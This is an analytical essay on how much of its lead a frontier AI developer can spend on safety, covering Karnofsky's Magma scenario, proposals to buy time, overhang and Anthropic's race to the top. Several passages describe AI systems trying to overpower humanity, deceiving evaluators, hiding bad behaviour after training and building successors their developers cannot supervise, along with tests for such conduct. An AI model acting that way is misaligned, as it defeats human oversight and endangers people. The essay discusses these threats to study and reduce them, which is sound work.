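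Other results suggest that the tax comes partly from how developers train their models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's initial training to improve its alignment, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that better training data eliminated the tax between two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The earlier model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger.

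The answer also depends on the definition of the alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training and sets it to zero if performance stays the same or improves, so it can never be negative.

All of these experiments measure performance. A model could lose no points on a reasoning test and still need months of checking before its developer could safely use it. The experiments also used current models, so they provide little evidence about the tax at the later peak that Cotton-Barratt expects.

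*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines the tax in a way that is more useful to a company deciding whether to spend its lead. Safety work counts as a tax if the company expects it to help align transformative AI but to reduce profits over the next 3 to 12 months. Safety work that increases profits is a "windfall", and rivals have their own reasons to adopt it. A leader therefore needs its lead for the work that rivals would skip. Tests of whether safety training improves a product don't measure how long that work would take.

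## Karnofsky's scenario of a company close to transformative AI

The size of the alignment tax determines how large a lead a careful developer needs. In 2022, Karnofsky instead took the lead as given. He imagined a company that was ahead of its rivals and within a year of building transformative AI, and asked what it should do.

### Why he imagined it happening soon

An action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop can do harm under another. For example, someone who thinks the outcome depends on who builds advanced AI first may want to help a careful company stay ahead, while someone who mainly fears competition may want all the companies to slow down together. To choose between such actions, including which grants to make, Karnofsky needed to know how serious the danger from misaligned AI is, which is hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away.

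In August 2022 Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting. An example of nowcasting is estimating who would win an election if people voted today, which is easier than predicting the real result.

A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ and whether that changes the advice. It also covers the cases where preparation is most valuable, because if transformative AI comes soon, the world will probably still resemble today's, and nobody will have long to work out a response. People can repeat the exercise as the world changes and see whether their conclusions change. This provides some feedback on a subject with few other sources of it, though Karnofsky doesn't call it a good source.

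Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, and he already suspected that his scenario's takeoff was too fast. It puts transformative AI a year away in a world much like today's, which requires a very fast takeoff. He thought the real change would probably be more gradual. A company might then be deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. He started with one large decision because it is easier to think about.

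The frontier in 2026 looks more like the gradual version, since the leading developer changes so often. A leader in that position must also decide which of its many models is worth spending its lead on.

### Magma and its margin

The company in the scenario is called Magma, a name Karnofsky borrowed from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, assumes the following:

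- Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year.
- It would do so with "human feedback on diverse tasks", which roughly means that people approve or disapprove of what a model does, on a very wide range of tasks, until it reliably wins approval.
- Without special precautions, AI trained this way would try to overpower humanity, and Magma could not easily tell.
- Magma has more than six months but less than two years to take those precautions before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI.

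The margin in the last assumption is similar to a lead, but it lasts until a rival deploys a comparable system rather than until a rival could build one. Karnofsky says this margin could come from better funding, algorithms and staff, or from rivals that are about as cautious as Magma. Suppose the nearest rival is one month behind but would spend eight months on safety before deploying. Magma would then have a one-month lead and a nine-month margin, but it could safely use the extra eight months only if it were right about the rival's intentions.

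Magma's lead does not limit how long the scenario lasts. Magma keeps trying to stay ahead, so the events could take more than two years.

In a long reply to Karnofsky, Charlotte Siegmann and the forecaster Eli Lifland questioned whether a lead of this size is likely. Developers may have more than two years if they cooperate, but if they compete, they may spy on each other, which could leave less than six months. Anything in between is arguably improbable. Only GPT-4 has topped Epoch AI's index for long enough to fall within Karnofsky's range, so a leader in 2026 would have needed cautious rivals to get even Magma's minimum lead.

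### The deployment problem

Karnofsky separates the technical problem of alignment from what he calls the deployment problem, which is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own.

Magma faces two kinds of risk. "Action risk" is the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe. "Inaction risk" is the risk that Magma holds back and someone else's AI causes one. Karnofsky therefore gives Magma the goal of reducing the chance that less cautious developers cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself.

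Magma doesn't simply refuse to build transformative AI, since that would remove the action risk but leave the inaction risk, which grows as rivals get closer. A powerful system that really was safe could reduce both risks by helping with alignment research and helping to defend the world against dangerous systems.

Karnofsky also imagines an International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It might be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. It tracks projects that could produce transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. If it were a nonprofit, it could monitor only the companies that agreed to monitoring.

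He imagines that the agency's power comes mainly from its reputation. It employs leading experts, and governments usually follow its recommendations, so it doesn't need fixed rules for what happens after each kind of event. It can also offer companies rewards. For example, its endorsement might help a company recruit staff or get computing power from suppliers that favour endorsed companies.

The agency is valuable to Magma because it can slow other developers down. If the IAIA delayed the most careless project by six months, and that project was the nearest threat, Magma could gain up to six months without doing any capability work.

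Karnofsky assumes that both organisations act well and trust each other, and he admits this is a rosy picture. Nothing like the IAIA existed when he wrote. He thought it was too early to push for a regulator, and that people should first work out how to monitor AI projects and tell whether a system is dangerous.

### Before Magma has a safe system

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases, though he expects the boundaries between them to be blurred. Phase 1 lasts until Magma has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. During this phase, Magma may already have trained a transformative model but be holding it back because it can't be confident enough that the model is aligned. Magma spends most of its lead on safety in this phase.

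Magma also has to protect its lead, which requires very strong security against theft of the model's weights. It publishes findings that mainly help with safety, but it is careful with information that would speed up other developers. If a finding does both, Magma might share it only with developers it considers cautious.

Magma also looks for deals with its rivals, from sharing information to full mergers. Rivals that owned shares in Magma, for example, would benefit from its success and have less reason to race against it. Karnofsky thinks deals could become easier once one company is clearly likely to develop transformative AI first, since in 2022 companies seemed to disagree widely about which of them would matter.

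Test results are the main reason for Magma to slow down. Karnofsky wants the company to search constantly for evidence that its safety methods are failing. It might take AI-written code that passed every normal check and examine it with a hundred times the usual effort. Or it might give a fairly weak AI the chance to seize control of a virtual environment, after promising to spend $10 million running that environment whatever the AI does. A separate team would keep a running estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

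If Magma finds a serious problem, it should conclude that its methods aren't good enough, look for better ones and warn others. It shouldn't just train the bad behaviour away and carry on, because the AI may learn only to hide it. If the danger is large, even if only for less cautious developers, Magma should use its evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. A general slowdown could give Magma much more time than its own limited lead.

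Magma's speed has other limits even when no test has failed. It should never have a poorly understood system that is vastly more powerful than the ones it already trusts. It may also need to stop AI systems from building successors that it can't supervise. Some safety work takes a long time however many people or AI systems help. For instance, finding and fixing a single security flaw can be quick, but developing a secure operating system could take much longer.

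Karnofsky says that before Phase 1 ends, the system must be "very unlikely" to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. He deliberately doesn't give a number, because he thinks people disagree too much about what the odds are by default and about which odds would be good enough. This leaves a company without a clear target when it decides how much of its lead to spend.

### Once it has one

In Phase 2, Magma has an aligned transformative system, but it now has reasons to hurry because less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. It uses its safe AI to find and fix security flaws, watch for signs of dangerous AI, and provide products that make it harder for dangerous systems to earn money or gain influence. It also uses this AI to research how to align more powerful successors, and it keeps improving its systems' capabilities so that they stay ahead of everyone else's.

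Karnofsky hopes that careful developers' early advantage will grow. They would deploy first, people would use their systems widely because they consider them safe, and the resulting resources would help build the next generation of systems.

Magma therefore needs to keep part of its lead for after Phase 1, both to protect the rest of the world and to stay ahead. If it starts with a twelve-month lead and spends nine months on alignment, it has three months to set up defences before a comparable but dangerous system is likely to appear. If it spends all twelve, its safe system may arrive no earlier than the first dangerous one.

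The hope could fail in several ways. Alignment methods may stop working as systems become more capable. Attacking may be so much easier than defending that dangerous AI could do catastrophic damage even if safe AI had several times the resources. Careless developers may invest more and pull ahead. A small lead would then not be enough, and someone would have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment.

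Karnofsky considers drastic measures for such cases, which could arise in either of the first two phases. The IAIA might recommend that governments suppress AI development or deployment worldwide, if necessary with cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force. He warns that asking for this could backfire if a government responded by deploying the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did.

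As a last resort, Magma might deploy AI that carries a real risk of catastrophe if others are about to deploy something even riskier. Karnofsky sets a high bar for this decision, since a developer may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. Magma would also have to compare two dangers that it can't measure well, one of them from a rival's system it may know little about.

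Phase 3 begins when the risk from misaligned AI is very low worldwide. The main danger then comes from people, including governments, who use AI to seize power. Magma no longer has to hold back for fear that AI will take over, and Karnofsky suggests that it could use its capabilities to benefit governments and other groups that are relatively good influences. This would require much more trust in the company's judgement than delaying a model would.

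Karnofsky describes the pressures on Magma in all three phases but gives no rule for weighing them, saying that the right priorities depend too much on the details of the situation.

### The race through a minefield

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), a version for general readers published on 22 December, compares the deployment problem to a race in which every runner wants to be in front but anyone who moves too quickly may step on a mine. A single mine could endanger all the runners, so a careful runner who slows down too much may still die when a less careful one reaches the mines first.

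By this comparison, a careful developer must go slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster, but fast enough that other developers' AI can't overpower it.

Karnofsky also divides everyone into cautious and incautious actors, whereas the earlier analysis follows a single leader. He hopes that at every point the cautious actors together will be able to stop the incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. If all the cautious developers gave up, the incautious ones would probably end up with the most powerful systems.

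On this view, the most important lead is the one that cautious developers as a group have over incautious ones. Suppose one careful company is a month ahead of another careful company and six months ahead of a careless one. If only the front-runner stopped, its nearest rival would catch up in a month, but that rival would at least be careful. If both careful companies stopped together, the careless one would need five months to catch up with the second and six to catch up with the first.

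Karnofsky writes that two companies that would both love to go slowly may still race because neither trusts the other to be careful. They could make a deal or merge, but any arrangement would have to comply with competition law.

Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary business incentives to make AI safe from catastrophe. Making it safe enough to sell could take much less work, particularly if the AI has only learned to hide its bad behaviour. Investors could even sue a standard corporation for giving up profit by not deploying a dangerous system. Karnofsky therefore wants AI companies to have governance that allows them to make such sacrifices. Without it, a company might be unable to spend even a long lead on safety.

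A low alignment tax would help the leader but wouldn't remove the danger. Karnofsky says the situation would still be "nerve-wracking" if safe AI took only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers might skip that 10%. If time rises in line with effort, Magma would need eleven months to build a system it could otherwise build in ten. Magma could easily take the extra month, and the remaining risk would come from developers that didn't.

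Evidence that the danger is low could also let careful developers move ahead more decisively. Karnofsky thinks this could be good because it would affect who leads. But he expects the evidence to be ambiguous, and a company that wants to hurry may read an unclear result as reassuring.

### How likely Magma is to succeed

Lifland and Siegmann estimated separately how likely Magma would be to avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. They also estimated how much the result depends on the number of people working to reduce the risk.

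| Estimate | Lifland | Siegmann |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Magma avoids catastrophe | 25% (10–50%) | 56% (42–78%) |
| Relative increase in risk if half of those people disappeared | 3% (0.5–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–2%) |

Each forecaster was 90% confident that their estimate would fall within the range given after a few months of thinking about it full-time. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%, and both central estimates fall between those limits.

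For the second row, Lifland and Siegmann wanted to know what would happen if the effort doubled, but they found it easier to imagine halving it and used that as a substitute. They measured the increase in risk as a share of the original chance of success. If the risk rises from 20% to 25%, for example, the increase is 5 points out of 80, or 6.25%. Lifland's 3% therefore means a rise in Magma's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 75.75%, and Siegmann's 0.4% means a rise from 44% to about 44.2%.

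Lifland's estimate is low because he thinks the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody controls. He became slightly more hopeful while writing the reply, because he came to think that a lot of effort in the final period could be important. Siegmann thought it fairly unlikely that effort could fix the problem.

These figures describe the number of people working on AI risk, whereas a lead provides time, so they do not show that Magma's margin is worthless. Lifland based his 25% on the assumption that Magma is fairly cautious and has at least six months, and he says he might otherwise be significantly more pessimistic.

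Siegmann's estimate also supports the premise that time close to transformative AI is worth more than time earlier. She gave Magma a 50% chance of having useful advanced AI assistants. If its AI was misaligned by default, she put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 50–90% with such assistants and 10% without them. On those numbers, a pause is worth far more once the assistants exist, or if it gives Magma time to build them.

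Lifland was less hopeful than Karnofsky about Phase 2. He expected attacking to be easier than defending, and thought Magma could probably keep the risk low for only a few years at most, although AI assistance might make those years equivalent to thousands or even millions of years of work by one researcher. He was also more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that people could safely trust with full control of the future, which is a much harder goal than building a safe assistant.

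### Letting another company go first

Lifland and Siegmann suggested another plan for Magma, in which leading developers would agree in advance to jointly deploy the most aligned AI, whoever built it. Magma might then hold back a fairly well aligned system because a rival's could turn out to be better.

They argue that alignment depends partly on luck, such as whether a company happened to choose a research approach that works, so the company that invests most in safety won't always have the safest AI. Suppose Magma starts with a 10% chance of building an AI that is aligned in the demanding sense, and its rival has a 4% chance. If testing Magma's system has a three-in-four chance of cutting Magma's 10% to zero and a one-in-four chance of raising it to 40%, the average is still 10%. But in three cases out of four, Magma would do better to let its rival try, because the rival's 4% chance would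 be higher than its own.

They also built a small model in which the rival puts three-quarters as much into alignment as Magma, luck can help or hurt either of them, and a test removes half the uncertainty about Magma's system. After the test, Magma prefers the rival's system about 30% of the time.

This gives a leader a use for its time that doesn't depend on staying in front. It can test its own AI and, if the results are bad, wait several more months or let the second company go ahead. In the 2013 race model, a leader with a very small lead could also do best by dropping out, because that made its rival race less recklessly. In Karnofsky's scenario, the leader would give way because the rival may have been luckier. The plan works only if the rival also tests its system honestly and would give way if its own results were worse.

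### How would the company know when to pause?

Karnofsky returned to the careful leader in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), which tells stories about how the world might fail. He described a company months ahead of its competitors that could put its money, best people and most advanced AI into safety research, and publish the results for everyone to use.

In a comment, a reader asked whether such a company, after putting capability research first for years to get ahead, would recognise the moment to "hit the pause button" and move its resources to safety. The reader worried that every AI company would see itself as the careful one and use this to justify continuing. The reader also asked whether Karnofsky expected companies to have tests for when to pause, or to "know it when they see it".

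Karnofsky's scenario assumes that Magma has good reason to think transformative AI is less than a year away. This is a large assumption, because a real company has to reach that judgement itself, while its investors, customers and rivals all give it reasons to conclude that the time hasn't come yet.

Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that, in theory, people who think constantly about the risks should be able to decide reasonably when to pause. But he thought there was a lot of important work to do in advance, including on safety standards, to make a pause more likely. He didn't name a test or capability level that should trigger a pause.

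In a list of ways to reduce the risk from AI, Karnofsky called helping AI companies the trickiest option and the one with the most potential for harm. Until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, he wrote, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast and raise money now so that it can do good later. He still thought the option could be worthwhile, because a lead of several months could allow a huge amount of automated safety research. He disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

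Karnofsky later worked on "if-then commitments", in which a developer states beforehand which capabilities would make it pause. He was trying to settle that question before the pressure to continue is greatest.

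## The 2022 case for buying time

Karnofsky assumed Magma would take safety seriously, but in November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez doubted that real developers would. They thought if OpenAI or DeepMind built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) within a few years, there was only about a 20% chance that the company would use any given safety measure from Karnofsky's scenario.

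*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* proposed that many alignment researchers stop working on alignment itself and try to delay dangerous AI. They would do this mostly by making developers more worried about the danger and giving them practical ways to slow down. The three writers believed that about 20% of alignment researchers were already doing this, and they wanted 40–60%. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and thought existing approaches to alignment would probably fail.

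### Why time near the end is worth more

In their best case, AI progress continues as normal until a developer is about to deploy a model that would improve itself into transformative AI. A test then reveals that the model is misaligned, so the developer slows down and warns the others. Larsen and colleagues gave several reasons why research would be more productive at that point than in 2022:

- More people would be working on alignment, and they would understand the problem better.
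- They would know the design of the system they had to align.
- They could use AI assistants, which might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable.

Slowing progress earlier, for example by publishing less, would also give the field more time to grow and learn. But it wouldn't give researchers more time in the period when they have AI assistants or know what the final design will look like. The 5-to-10 figure is a guess, and it depends on the assistants helping safety research more than capability research, or on developers holding back capability work once the assistants exist.

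### Comparing it with direct research

Emrik, a reader of the post, turned the comparison into a formula. Suppose dangerous AI is n years away and p people do alignment research. One of them switches to buying time and delays dangerous AI by m years. That person gives up n years of research, but everyone in the field gains m years. If all of them are equally productive, switching is worthwhile when

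mp > n.

With 300 researchers and ten years to go, a 12-day delay adds about as much research time as one person would contribute by doing research for the full ten years. Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. With the same numbers, and ignoring that adjustment, a person who spent the ten years buying time would delay dangerous AI by 18 to 60 days. The group called its assumptions conservative, but it was still revising the calculation and had not published it.

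Even a 12-day delay is a lot for one person to cause. If 30,000 people contribute equally to ten years of AI progress, each accounts for about three hours of it. To delay AI by 12 days, someone would have to slow it by 100 times as much as an average capability researcher speeds it up. Persuading the head of a leading company might achieve that, but few people are in a position to do so.

The case also depends on how much researchers differ in ability. Larsen and colleagues thought the best might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median, so median researchers could switch to buying time for the best with little loss to research. They wanted to reduce the share of researchers working directly on alignment from about 80% to 50%. If all researchers were equally productive, ten years' work would then take sixteen, and the switch would have to delay dangerous AI by six years to make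 up for the lost research. If those who left had been producing only 5% of the results, a delay of about six months would be enough. But they admitted that it is extremely hard to tell which of the most promising junior researchers will turn out to be the best.

Carlsmith also supports a significant effort to restrain AI development, but he rejects the view that the safety community should move almost entirely from technical work to restraint. Even if alignment is hard, he thinks it is worth trying to make AI systems safe, especially those that would do alignment research.

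### What they wanted people to do

Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022), in *Ways to buy time*, listed seven kinds of action. (The first two are the forum names of Wasil and Jimenez.)

1. Talk to the researchers who are building advanced AI about its risks.
2. Write explanations of those risks that rely less on philosophy and more on experiments.
3. Demonstrate alignment failures in existing models.
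4. Find flaws in the alignment methods that developers plan to rely on.
5. Hold events that bring together developers and alignment researchers.
6. Support or join the safety and governance teams inside the companies.
7. Promote safety standards, such as limits on publishing capability research.

They thought the most important activities were talking to researchers, demonstrating failures and holding events. In their view, one or two good teams could run all the events, but there was room for five or more to work on demonstrations. In one of their examples, Magma asks outside evaluators to test a model before release. The tests show that the model deceives people in some situations, so Magma delays the release and works with the evaluators on a solution. The evaluators they had in mind, led by Beth Barnes, later became METR.

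Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the posts appeared, was one of two experienced readers who thought the plan could backfire. He argued that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. He considered buying time one of the best uses of his own time, but the idea of 10,000 people attempting it terrified him.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, made a similar point in a comment on *Ways to buy time*. He had asked at least 19 people to argue for working on AI alignment, and only two made a case that he didn't find clearly flawed. He therefore expected mass outreach to spread false beliefs. He liked other proposals in *Ways to buy time*, such as safety standards, but thought people could pursue them much better from inside AI companies. His comment weakens the claim that outsiders can buy time, although a small number of skilled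 outsiders might still be able to.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and other institutions to restrain the whole field. The employees' letter of that July had already asked for an option to buy time.

### Delaying everyone and delaying the leader

Only the leading developer can spend a lead, and doing so gains no more time than the lead itself. Anyone can try to buy time, whether or not one developer is ahead, and a delay that affects every developer isn't limited by the size of the lead. It also preserves the lead and can even lengthen it. If every developer had to work at half speed, a six-month lead would become a twelve-month one, because the next developer would need twice as long to close the same gap.

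The two can also overlap, for example when a leader decides to stop because of an outside test. Larsen and colleagues said that slowing the leading developer does not reduce racing, and recommended it mainly when a careful developer is well ahead.

The table compares several kinds of delay in a scenario where the leader would normally reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 18.

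| What happens | Leader reaches it | Rival reaches it | When the extra time comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 18 | None |
| Everyone stops for six months now | Month 18 | Month 24 | Now |
| A rule stops only the leader for six months now | Month 18 | Month 18 | Now |
| The leader stops for six months at the end | Month 18 | Month 18 | At the end |
| The rival loses three months, and the leader stops for nine at the end | Month 21 | Month 21 | At the end |

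After a general stop, the leader still has a six-month lead to spend, so the first dangerous system could arrive as late as month 24.

Some recent proposals rely on delaying all AI developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, to put off superintelligence until 2040. No company could delay that long without losing its lead. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, which would probably leave each developer with a smaller lead.

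### Saving the lead for later

Zach Stein-Perlman combined the two ideas in *Slowing AI*, a 2023 series of posts supported by the research group AI Impacts. He wrote that "slowing AI" is often a poor name for the goal, which also includes extending "crunch time", the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models.

*Slowing AI* argued that most efforts to buy time now don't reduce the time available later. For instance, a policy that slows dangerous AI today makes similar policies more likely in future. But if leading developers can choose when to burn their lead, "burning it now prevents them from burning it later".

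He therefore advised anyone trying to slow AI to preserve the gap between the leading developers and the rest. A larger gap lets the leaders slow down later and makes it easier for them to coordinate, and it may reduce racing. This gives outsiders a reason to slow the followers, as in the last row of the table. Slowing them delays the first dangerous system only if the leader then stops, because otherwise the leader would still get there in month 12. Stein-Perlman accordingly wrote in *Stopping dangerous AI* that the amount of slowing near the end depends on how far ahead the safety-conscious developers are and how well the leading ones coordinate.

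A reader called Mau had made much the same point in a comment on Larsen and colleagues' post. Mau wrote that careful developers who slow down early, using up their leads, may gain time now but lose more valuable time at the end. Standards and agreements that reduce racing at the end do not have this drawback.

Measures that seem alike can affect the gap between the leader and its followers in opposite ways. Stein-Perlman expected more expensive computing power to slow all developers about equally, and less sharing of ideas to slow the followers most. Larsen and colleagues noted that a technique that was already public had made Google's PaLM language model about 15% faster.

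### A rule that slows only the leader

Stein-Perlman's example of a measure that reduces the gap is a temporary ban on training runs larger than 10^25 operations. Only the leading developers were near that size in 2023, so the followers could continue up to the limit and catch up.

Such a ban buys time by delaying the first dangerous system, but it also spends the leader's lead, even though the leader didn't choose to. In the table, the ban and the leader's own late stop both move the first dangerous system to month 18. But the ban uses the six months early, when nobody has the AI assistants or the dangerous model to study. If research at the end really is 5 to 10 times as valuable, the late stop is worth 30 to 60 months of research at today's rate, and the ban about six.

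The ban's one advantage is that the leader can't change its mind, while a late stop helps only if the leader makes it. On these numbers, the early ban is better than leaving the lead alone only if the chance of a late stop is below 10–20%. This comparison leaves out the other risks of a closer race, which also count against the ban.

### Whether less careful developers would gain

Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that it might slow the careful developers and let a less careful one build AGI first. The post gave four replies:

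- OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were probably more than six months ahead of less careful competitors.
- Practices such as outside audits could spread to new developers, since talented researchers might refuse to work for a company without them.
- Some measures, such as making it harder for new companies to enter the field, would slow AI and lengthen the lead at the same time.
- Most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment, so a better chance of finding one was worth some loss in the chance that the winner would use it.

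The first reply has held up badly, because by August 2026 Moonshot, which was not among the developers named, had passed DeepMind's owner, Google, on Epoch AI's index. The last reply depends on whether a delay raises the chance of finding a solution enough to offset the lower chance that the winner uses it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone finds a solution and an 80% chance that the winner uses it, which gives a 16% chance of success. If a delay raises the first figure to 30% and lowers the second to 60%, the chance of success rises to 18%. If it lowers the second to 50%, the chance falls to 15%.

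Poorly designed regulation could slow only the careful developers. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky warned that rules with many loopholes would depend on people's honesty. Those most worried about the risks might then leave AI development, while those less worried raced ahead.

### Whether computing power would pile up

Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities might jump. Writers call this potential for sudden growth an "overhang". According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without the limit. Lifting the limit gradually should therefore reduce the danger.

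*Cruxes for overhang* points out that how much of its lead a developer loses by pausing also depends on how far it can catch up afterwards. The earlier example, in which a leader pauses for three months and keeps one month of a four-month lead, assumes that its progress resumes at the old rate, without a jump. If the leader can instead catch up to where it would have been, it soon regains its four-month lead, but its capabilities rise quickly and the pause causes little lasting delay. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured how far developers would catch up.

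Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for precedents for overhang and concluded that there were none. In discussion of the paper, warship tonnage figures suggested a possible case in the US Navy between the world wars, and perhaps in the Italian navy, but in no other great power's. A reader of the version published by AI Impacts replied that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop. AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper, so the lack of precedents is only weak reassurance.

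A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The two generations used as evidence came out about two years apart, and at that rate the money would buy 8 times as much. At these two rates, a leader that paused for only three months would get 19% to 41% more computing power for the same money. Overhang is therefore a much greater worry for long general pauses than for spending a lead.

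*Against argument from overhang risk* replies that the direct effect of a pause is more time, and that critics need to show that the later jump would outweigh this benefit. The jump might outweigh it if time at the end is as valuable as Larsen and colleagues thought. Suppose a two-year pause adds 24 months of ordinary research but shortens the final stage, when AI assistants are available. If each month in that stage is worth 5 ordinary months, the pause does more harm than good once it shortens the stage by more than about five months. If each is worth 10, the threshold is about two and a half months.

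### Whether anyone would use the time

Buying time also helps little unless people use it well. One participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would help only if people used it to set up institutions that would still reduce risk after it ended. Others objected that a pause in 2023 would come too early.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people worried about dangerous AI should at least consider trying to prevent or delay it. One possible objection she listed was that safety work may be best done just before the dangerous system exists. In that case, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can, stop, and do the safety work there. She added that if safety work done in advance is nearly useless, an early delay may do no harm but would gain little. This objection to buying time early is also close to the argument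 for saving a lead and spending it at the end.

A related complaint was that people solve problems by working on them rather than by hoping others will do so later. Larsen and colleagues replied that a delay also gives more time to those already working on the hardest parts, and that anyone with a promising approach should continue with it. But they conceded that moving researchers into buying time would reduce alignment research that year, so some of the added time would only make up for the lost work.

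## Anthropic's race to the top

Larsen and colleagues mostly wanted people to persuade AI developers to be more careful. Anthropic's "race to the top" is based on its founders' view that a company could also persuade other developers to be more careful by competing with them.

### How practices spread

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains the mechanism mainly through hiring:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that other companies lack.
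2. Some candidates choose Anthropic because of it.
3. They tell the companies they turned down why they did so.
4. Those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei asks recruits to take the third step, and says the fourth almost always follows once a few have done so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is mostly implicit and decentralised, although asking recruits to pass on a message is more deliberate.

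He also describes two routes that don't depend on anyone rewarding Anthropic. Other companies can use the safety techniques it publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry.

The evidence about hiring is Amodei's own account, which gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, leading rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. A rival might still adopt the practice, but would have less reason to keep it after noticing the mistake.

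Recruits and reporters also hear about a company's promise long before they can tell whether the company has kept it, so a rival can get much of the benefit just by making one.

### From scaling policies to pacing

An early use of the phrase appears in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), given in the UK on 1 November 2023. Amodei hoped for a race to the top in scaling policies, which are company rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Companies and countries would build on each other's ideas, and governments would turn the best of them into regulation. He didn't mention recruits or customers as the force behind this race.

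The market had become more prominent by 2024, when TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported Amodei's argument that the way Anthropic competes could start a race to the top. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists starting such a race among the company's values. In early 2025, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He said Anthropic had paid for this research and published it for years when it had no commercial value. He also said that other companies sometimes do something great and Anthropic follows them.

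By September 2026, Amodei was no longer relying on competition alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still described the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. He promised that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and he called on governments to require the same of its rivals. He also wanted companies to coordinate on limiting the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.

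### Influence and restraint

A race to the top could succeed even if a careless rival reached powerful AI first, as long as that rival had copied enough of a careful company's practices. Many people take the phrase to mean that the careful company should get there first, a plan that would fail if a careless rival won. Amodei rejected this reading in November, writing that the phrase does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

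The confusion is understandable because Anthropic also gives reasons for staying ahead. The same essay says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. An outside critique, *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, describes the company's strategy as staying at the frontier to influence policy and racing to build roughly human-level AI that can help with alignment. These arguments are separate from the race to the top, and they could be wrong even if safer practices do spread.

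The race to the top is meant to make other developers' systems safer by changing what those developers do, whereas a company spending its lead would slow down to make its own systems safer.

A company can influence its rivals without spending its lead, and the reverse is also possible. It could publish its safety techniques and let in outside evaluators while still building new models at full speed. Or it could spend three months of its lead without telling anyone, which would not influence rivals. Anthropic showed restraint with its first model, Claude, but there is little sign that this influenced other developers. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic delayed Claude's release by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, and the race started anyway.

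A race to the top can conflict with spending a lead on safety, since a company that spends its lead loses some of the influence that comes from being in front. In the best case, every rival would copy the leader's pause and the leader would keep its whole lead. But a rival that pauses gives up a chance to overtake, while one that publishes a safety policy gives up very little. The race to the top's usefulness for slowing AI down therefore depends on whether rivals also copy practices that require them to give up a competitive advantage.

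### Scaling policies

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a scaling policy. Amodei credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

Amodei said in 2025 that the other companies had all followed Anthropic within a few months. OpenAI did, publishing a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months, until May 2024. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months, and argues that this is slow for a race.

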